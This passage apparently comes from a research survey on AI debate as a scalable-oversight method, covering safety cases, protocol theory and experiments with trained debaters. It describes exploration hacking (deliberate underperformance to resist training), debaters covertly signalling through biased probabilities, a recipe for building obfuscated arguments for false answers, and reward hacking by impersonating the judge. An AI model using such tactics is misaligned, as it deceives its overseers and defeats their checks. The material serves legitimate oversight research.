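1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium, and no much better strategy remains elsewhere.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

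The last part requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do and k the number of decisions between training updates. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Debate continues to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the verdicts. This is called online training. It lets the system adapt when the questions change and makes it harder to behave well only during the original training. Over T decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, would grow no faster than

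ρk√T + ρε′T.

If the number of decisions quadruples, the first term doubles but the second quadruples. Online training limits the damage from changing conditions, but errors that debate fails to catch keep adding up at the same rate.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask whether the agent could make enough errors in one run to succeed at sabotage. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 actions is bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run contains about ten bad actions and practically never 50. If errors cluster, up to one run in five could contain 50 bad actions at the same average error rate. The expected number of bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate, is therefore not enough to rule out sabotage.

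The final report gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The developers use the report only if every debate finds it true. If each verdict were correct 86% of the time, independently, a false report would pass five debates about once in 19,000 attempts, and a true report would pass less than half the time. But a false report that exploits a mistake repeated in every debate might pass all five as easily as one.

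### What the safety case leaves unproved

Exploration hacking might keep debaters from ever reaching the equilibrium. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain successful strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, both debaters might avoid a counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters have not passed up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

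The next opponent might find what the last one missed, as happened with the attacks on KataGo. An opponent that is holding back would also make the test look reassuring. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on chosen tasks, and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their abilities. However, monitoring could detect the behavior, and fine-tuning on good examples quickly reversed it.

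Another gap concerns the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random ones to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They prove that for any number m above 1, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most m mistakes if the judge is always right, but the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to m × k if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. Debaters see only a verdict on the exchange they had, so one wrong verdict can mislead them for many rounds.

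In one of Lechner and colleagues' constructions, the misjudged rounds are random, and every strategy still averages at least one and a half mistakes per misjudged round. These constructions are deliberate worst cases, and they do not show how language models would respond to a judge's errors. But they do mean that developers cannot assume random errors will cancel out.

The second part of the safety case also relies on a hypothetical process that examines every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about each line. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with far less work. Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that most answers would still be correct if debate differed slightly from this process. They also note that some truths, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend with a step-by-step argument.

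The safety case does not cover high-stakes settings, where a few mistakes could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. One idea for these settings is to debate several candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Even for low-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

Even if wrong verdicts were rare, debaters could still choose among arguments that all lead to the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that slightly biases its probability estimates to convey information about an unrelated matter. Small biases do not change who wins, but the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.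 Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar problem in research reports, where true but misleading statements could pass a debate about whether the report is true.

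## Debate protocols that ask for less than optimal play

The rules of a debate affect how hard it is to play well. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each range contains to choose the right half to dispute. Other rules might let him win with much less computation. Researchers have published several such protocols since 2023, mainly in response to a problem that appeared in debates between people.

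### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people debated before human judges. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. These support a false answer with many steps, only a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

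Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says it has no factors can split the candidates into two ranges and claim that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that the claim is false for at least one range, but always picking a range that contains a factor would amount to factoring the number.

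The honest debater starts in a won position in terms of game value, because every round offers a choice that keeps the win. The smaller factor is one of about 2^1024 candidates below the number's square root, so halving that range down to one candidate takes about 1,024 rounds. A debater who guesses has an even chance in each round of making an error that changes the game value. After the first error, the dishonest debater's claim that the remaining range contains no factors is true, and they only have to keep repeating it. KataGo failed on endgames that an exact solver handles in about a second, but no known program could find the right moves here in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors to create the position.

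Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. They also note that other researchers had already pointed out that optimal play might require too much computation. Their new finding is that people can create such positions in ordinary debates. They managed it for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The method is roughly this:

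1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer.
4. Repeat with further sub-claims.

If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. So the debater has almost certainly assumed something false that helps the wrong answer, and doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false.

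A judge can't just reject long arguments of this kind, because honest ones often look the same. Two honest arguments about the physics questions had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. This is a much smaller class of questions than the one in Theorem 1. But the evidence from people is informal, and nobody systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws.

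### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to leave no part of the argument unwritten. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does this with a simple protocol:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

An honest Alice carries out the reasoning, and an honest Bob checks each step. Each needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem step by step, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Obfuscation fails because Bob can examine every step himself.

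Human judgements vary, so one version of the protocol lets Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them say it has such a flaw.

This version works well only if small errors in her probabilities can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. In the paper, a number K measures this. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published constants require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an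 error of one part in 600. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version could presumably work with much less precision.

The bigger limitation is that Alice must write everything out. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people cannot follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version people can follow may be far too long to produce. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. Obfuscated arguments become possible again if Alice instead writes down her own 1,000 steps and explains only the one Bob picks. This takes 2,000 steps in total, but Bob must know which step is false before she has explained it.

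The same post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in a certain range. If she confidently says no, he can prove her wrong. This requires Bob to invent questions that look just like the real ones but whose answers he secretly knows. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, nobody knows how to do that efficiently, so the method doesn't work in general.

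### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the step-by-step breakdown but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. In most rounds, the protocol measures his error by comparing his probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with a human judgement.

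Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to choose one to dispute, he would pick a true one nine times out of ten. In this protocol, he can instead give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

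A dishonest Bob could abuse this rule by expressing a little doubt about everything. If a true conclusion depends on 99 sub-claims all being true, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 99% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. ρ is 99 when all 99 sub-claims must be true, but only about 4 when the conclusion needs just a majority and two thirds of the sub-claims are true. In the second case, 1% doubts add up to at most about 4%.

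An honest Alice must find a stable argument and know the correct answer to every part of it. Bob doesn't need to know the answers, but his probabilities must be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth on average. The paper proves that he can do this with a limited amount of computation beyond hers, which includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99, so the protocol suits only arguments with a few sub-claims per round.

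The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. It constructs the strategy by gradually correcting his probabilities, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. Training would have to find something similar without those answers, and a first attempt to train language models with the protocol failed.

The guarantee covers imperfect players, but only if they play very close to an equilibrium. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, for Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, the theorem requires that neither side could raise its average payoff by more than about 0.0000024 by changing strategy. An honest Alice earns only about 0.00024 per debate against an honest Bob, so this tolerance is 1% of her reward. The theorem also allows the conditions on stability and on Alice's knowledge to each fail for only about two questions in a million.

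The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

### Checking a random sub-claim

Li, Xun and Chen also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same problems, published in 2026. In this version, Bob no longer estimates probabilities.

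1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Both sides accept in advance a rule for combining the answers, such as majority vote, and her answers must support her claim under that rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with it.
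4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge decides whether Alice's answer to the last sub-claim is right.

In the main example, an AI system called Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two thirds of them, or 66, support it. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single lie is enough to change the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

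| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18.3% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 50 |

The sensitivity in the last column is fractional block sensitivity, the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. He makes the total weight as small as possible, and this total is ρ. He then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

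With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough. The total weight is then 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block. The weights of these sub-claims add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false sub-claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

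At ρ = 4 and five rounds, the probability that one repetition catches a lie is at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 1,024 repetitions give a good chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 give a 99% chance. Li and colleagues let the number of repetitions grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so that a missed lie becomes less likely as questions get longer. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final sub-claims, but each repetition needs only one human judgement. However, if Alice relied on majorities of 50 to 49 throughout, ρ^d would be 50^5, or more than 300 million.

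The protocol does not help Bob in the factoring debate. Both ranges must be free of factors, so ρ is only 2, but 1,024 rounds would require about 2^1024 repetitions. Dividing the candidates into many more ranges would shorten the debate but raise ρ, so the number of repetitions would stay about the same.

### A fixed recipe or a best reply

When the conclusion is false and ρ = 4, the protocol still works even if Bob's random choice is a value-changing error up to three quarters of the time. Repeating the debate helps because Bob, unlike KataGo in problem C.3, makes a new random choice each time. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, so a single loss shows that Alice is dishonest or doesn't know all the answers.

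Bob uses the same strategy whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues call this strategy dominant, meaning it is best against every opponent. A Bob who already knew which papers Alice was lying about could do better in a single debate, but with enough repetitions Bob's usual strategy wins with near certainty, so no other strategy can improve on it by more than a tiny amount.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker result called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then finds the best reply to it. Here Alice leads and Bob follows, so Bob's best probabilities depend on how Alice currently argues. If training changes her arguments, his old probabilities may no longer work. The recommended training schedule therefore updates Bob several times for each update to Alice.

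| Protocol | What the honest side must do | Questions covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Either side may need unlimited computation | All of PSPACE | Dominant strategy, for every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice writes out the full argument; Bob checks all of it | Those with a full argument that people could check | Dominant strategy, for every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice finds a stable argument and answers every part; Bob gives probabilities she cannot fault | Those with a stable argument | Stackelberg equilibrium, on average over questions |
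| Block-sensitivity debate | Alice does the same; Bob calculates ρ and picks at random | Those with a stable argument | Dominant strategy, for every question |

The difference matters for imperfect players because finding a best reply is hard. KataGo's developers trained it against known ring attacks, but an attack with a slightly different ring still beat it. A Bob who follows a fixed procedure doesn't need to relearn anything when Alice changes tactics. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable, though they report no experiments.

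Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because the supporting papers are interchangeable. For an arbitrary rule with many sub-claims, he might have to consider an enormous number of sensitive blocks.

The protocol also leaves little room for errors by anyone else. At five rounds and ρ = 4, a careful liar might lose only one debate in 1,024. If the human judge misjudged 1% of the final sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose about ten times as often as the liar. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it defines the right answer by what the judge says.

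### Finding a stable argument

Bob now has a simple task, while Alice's is as hard as before. To win with a true answer, she must break the question down, know the true answer to every part she might have to defend, and keep ρ below the limit at every level. If she knows the answer but can't find a stable argument for it, she loses. The protocol then gives no answer, which is safer than accepting a false one but doesn't help anyone who needs to know.

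It is unknown how often this would happen. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that stable arguments should be common in empirical science and law, where conclusions often rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs tend to lack this stability, because one false step can ruin them. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the rest.

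Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced that protocol on an online forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Beth Barnes replied. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the problem had always been how to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile. She would prefer a protocol that detects when the debaters would notice a flaw. For example, mathematicians can quickly judge whether a step in the proof of a primality test is right, but they have no similar intuition about which range contains a factor of a number.

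Her objection applies equally to the block-sensitivity protocol, which accepts the same arguments. The objection is strongest for knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. A system might learn to translate a language well from text in that language alone, without having any argument that a person could check. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

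Another participant proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

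### How much checking is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can ask for human judgements on m of the final ones. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, the flaws can always be placed so that the checker's chance of telling a false conclusion from a true one improves by at most m/ρ^d.

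The proof builds this placement from the top of the tree down. However the checker divides its attention among the sub-claims of the main claim, at least one sensitive block gets no more than a 1/ρ share, and the flaws go there. The same step is repeated inside each sub-claim of that block, for d levels in all. To be right 99% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, a checker therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgements. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000, compared with about 4,700 repetitions to catch a lie 99% of the time in the actual protocol.

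This limit assumes that all the final questions are different and that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn about it only by asking questions. Bob's own predictions of human answers count towards the total, so people don't have to make 1,000 judgements. But Bob can't find the flaw by looking at only a few of the final questions.

Some proof systems in computer science avoid such limits by using the judging program itself as well as its answers. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement. They see more promise in weakening the black-box assumption in some other way, or in using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. They also discuss a July 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi that needs no opposing debater. It works when the result would survive errors in a small share of the human answers, or when those answers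 follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### Learning what the judge accepts

All these protocols assume that the debaters can already predict the judge's answers. Lechner and colleagues instead study debaters that have to learn to predict those answers from the judge's verdicts. In each round, the Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer to a new question, the Responder argues against it, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face.

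One of their results guarantees that, even with imperfect debaters, the number of wrong answers is at most the number of debates the Proposer loses plus the number the Responder loses but could have won. A false answer always has a refutation, so when the Proposer gives a false answer, either the Responder refutes it and the Proposer loses, or the Responder misses a win. If the Proposer loses 30 debates out of 1,000 and the Responder misses 20 wins, at most 50 answers are wrong. The Proposer's losses are easy to count, but counting the missed wins requires knowing which arguments were refutable.

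The missed wins matter because a lazy Responder can hide errors. Lechner and colleagues describe an example in which the same question comes up repeatedly. The Proposer can choose between two arguments. One always leads the judge to the true answer, and with the other, the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss.

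If the Responder always objects, the Proposer finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the weak argument. In that case it wins every debate and never corrects itself, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. Judging the Responder by its worst-case number of losses does not penalise it for always agreeing, because a perfect Proposer would beat every Responder every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend minimising regret, which for the Responder counts only the debates it could have won.

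Low regret doesn't guarantee learning. In the paper's example where only cooperating debaters learn, competing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. This difference seems to come more from the worst-case criterion than from competition. On most questions in the example, the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments works, so it may lose half its debates however well it plays. If it also guesses on the one question it could learn, it does no worse by the worst-case criterion. A Proposer that remembered the judge's verdict on that question would also meet the criterion, but would get the question wrong at most once.

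Lechner and colleagues use the tree of all possible debates and verdicts to calculate a number they call the debate learning dimension. For cooperating debaters whose strategies involve no chance, it equals the most mistakes the best strategy can be forced to make. If the dimension is m and k verdicts are wrong, mistakes can grow in proportion to m × k. The upper limit grows at the same rate, since a strategy that uses chance makes at most 16 × m × k mistakes on average. These results ignore computing time, and the best strategy may have to consider every possible future debate before choosing what to say.

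## Experiments with trained debaters

A strategy that considers every possible future debate can work in a proof, but real debaters have to find their arguments by sampling, searching or training. Researchers have tried all three since 2018. They usually report how often the judge picks the right answer, which does not show how well the debaters played. An honest debater may lose because it missed a winning argument, or because the judge would have rejected every argument for the truth, in which case it made no error.

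### Debates about pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment, using images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The debaters see the image but the judge does not. The honest debater names the true digit and the dishonest one names a false digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time, choosing only from pixels that contain some ink. After four or six pixels, the judge picks whichever of the two digits looks more likely. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels.

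The debaters were untrained and chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move. The search ran the judge at the end of every line of play, so the debaters didn't have to predict its output and could make mistakes only by searching too little.

For each image, the debaters played one game for each of the nine false digits, and the honest debater had to win all nine. Random variation in the search favors the liar under this rule, because the liar needs to win only one game. Irving and colleagues reduced the variation by playing each game three times and averaging the results.

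| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit, single games | Debate, liar commits to a digit, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 87.7% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, averaging the three searches removed about a tenth of the honest debater's losses. Imperfect search had therefore lowered the honest debater's win rate by at least a percentage point, even in a six-move game with a fully known judge. The full effect could be larger, because averaging cannot remove mistakes that all three searches make.

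Many of the remaining losses probably come from the rules. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. The honest debater could refute this by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules forbid it. Requiring the liar to commit to one digit also made much more difference than the search noise.

### Debates about short stories

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested language models on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations they chose, which a separate tool checked against the text. Over three rounds, one debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

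Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. They did not train the debaters. With the strongest debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without debaters, the figures were 48% and 60%. A model that could read the story being debated scored 92.5%.

A tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models, tested whether debating skill favors the truth. Stronger debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer. The judge was also more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued against each other. Khan and colleagues regard these results as weak evidence that optimal play would favor the truth. The tournament does not show how much better its best debater could have been.

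The researchers read the debates that human judges had decided incorrectly. The most common cause of the wrong decisions was a weak argument by the honest debater, usually a badly chosen quotation, and the researchers concluded that the debaters were "far from optimal." This is unusually direct evidence of playing errors, because anyone with the story can look for a better quotation. To prove that a particular quotation caused the loss, researchers would have to replace it and ask the judge again.

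In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used similar questions but trained the debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, continued the debate from both, and learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

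The final debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The starting version therefore had an exploitability (the most an opponent can gain above an even score) of at least 0.325. The result gives no such lower bound for the final version, because it faced no stronger opponent.

The debaters also seem not to have learned effective rebuttal, a central part of the game. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading speeches whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Either the models refuted each other poorly or the judge ignored their refutations. The theoretical guarantee relies on debaters refuting lies, but here the judge benefited mainly from comparing two sets of evidence. Training did improve that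 evidence, and the final debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

Arnesen and colleagues note that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found similar benefits for reading comprehension but could not reproduce them on other tasks. The claim that stronger debaters help judges find the truth is therefore best supported for tasks where debaters can show the judge evidence it cannot otherwise see.

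### Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

In mathematics, the judge can see the whole problem but may not be able to solve it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in a well-known American competition. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.

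The same network played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob received the rest. The judge did not change during training and had no access to the correct answers.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% when Alice trained without Bob, and 77.3% when true answers provided the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results. These figures come from four debate runs, three runs without Bob and only one with true answers.

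The difference grew after the peak. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. Alice's accuracy fell while the reward rose. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Part of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

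A further experiment shows that Bob could have known more than the judge learned from the debate. Kenton and colleagues gave Bob fixed solutions and used the true answers to reward Bob for classifying them correctly as right or wrong. Bob learned to do this. When the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

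The word limit was essential. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. Bob had become very good at winning under this judge, but the verdicts were nearly useless. Getting closer to optimal play helps only if the truth wins under optimal play, and with this judge and no word limit it probably did not.

Kenton and colleagues expect players to learn to exploit the judge during training unless the rules restrict them. They describe a concurrent project with easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

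They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff and invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, though some of Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations against Bob rather than good arguments.

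### Searching a small tree of arguments

Training changes both debaters at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, adjusts each debater's strength separately. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests it also writes 20 replies to each critique. The judge scores every finished exchange, and the researchers work backwards through the tree of solutions, critiques and replies as if it were a small board game.

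An invented example with two solutions, each with two critiques, shows how a stronger critic can change Alice's choice. Each score is the judge's estimated probability that the solution is correct.

| Alice's solution | Score after first critique | Score after second critique | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

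Alice does better with the wrong solution if Bob picks a critique at random, but better with the correct one if he always picks the more damaging critique.

Arcadia Alignment applied this to 28 programming, formal proof and visual puzzle tasks, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming tasks, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the effect, but making Bob choose better critiques produced no measurable further gain on any of the three kinds of task.

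An optimal critic might still help, because the stronger Bob used only the best of ten critiques drawn at random from the 50, with repeats allowed. The chance that those ten included the best of the 50 is 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18%. Arcadia Alignment also warns that sampling noise could hide a small improvement.

Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that it is essential to train Bob alongside Alice, because in their preliminary tests a fixed critic helped no more than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Training lets Alice discover tricks that work on many questions, and a fixed Bob cannot adapt to them. Selecting among samples for one question at a time gives Alice less chance to develop such tricks.

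Researchers can calculate the best move exactly within a sampled tree, which is the closest these experiments come to a tablebase. But the best of 50 critiques may be much weaker than the one a perfect debater would find. Building a full tree also costs about $500 per question for the debater alone.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. In this kind of debate, Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they debated questions about long stories. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and voted several times on each final sub-claim.

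Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob updated every round and learned directly from the judge's labels. Alice updated every fifth round, so she updated at most 20 times.

Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, with large swings between rounds. Alice's average reward remained mostly negative, and her behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to one half.

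Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, but their experiment gives little support for this. Bob learned from labels, as in ordinary supervised training, so Bob's failure is not evidence of a problem with the game's rewards. Alice changed too little to show what behavior those rewards would eventually produce. Small models, few updates and noisy labels could also explain the outcome. Guan and Hou list several of these as limitations and do not report how often the debates reached the right final answer.

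They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. For later work, they sensibly plan to start with claims that a program can check and to train Bob on those claims before Alice starts to adapt. They would add arguments with hidden flaws only once both learn reliably.

### Differences in strength

Researchers often rate debaters on the Elo scale from chess. A player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of

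1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how the success of oversight depends on this gap. Engels and colleagues studied debate, the party game Mafia, hidden backdoors in code, and wargames. They considered nested oversight, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one, which can then supervise a still stronger one. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate. In all four games, success became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

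These ratings compare players with each other, so they do not show how far any player is from perfect play. Two evenly matched debaters may both play badly. Jones had a perfect Hex player to compare with, but nobody has a perfect debater for debates in natural language.

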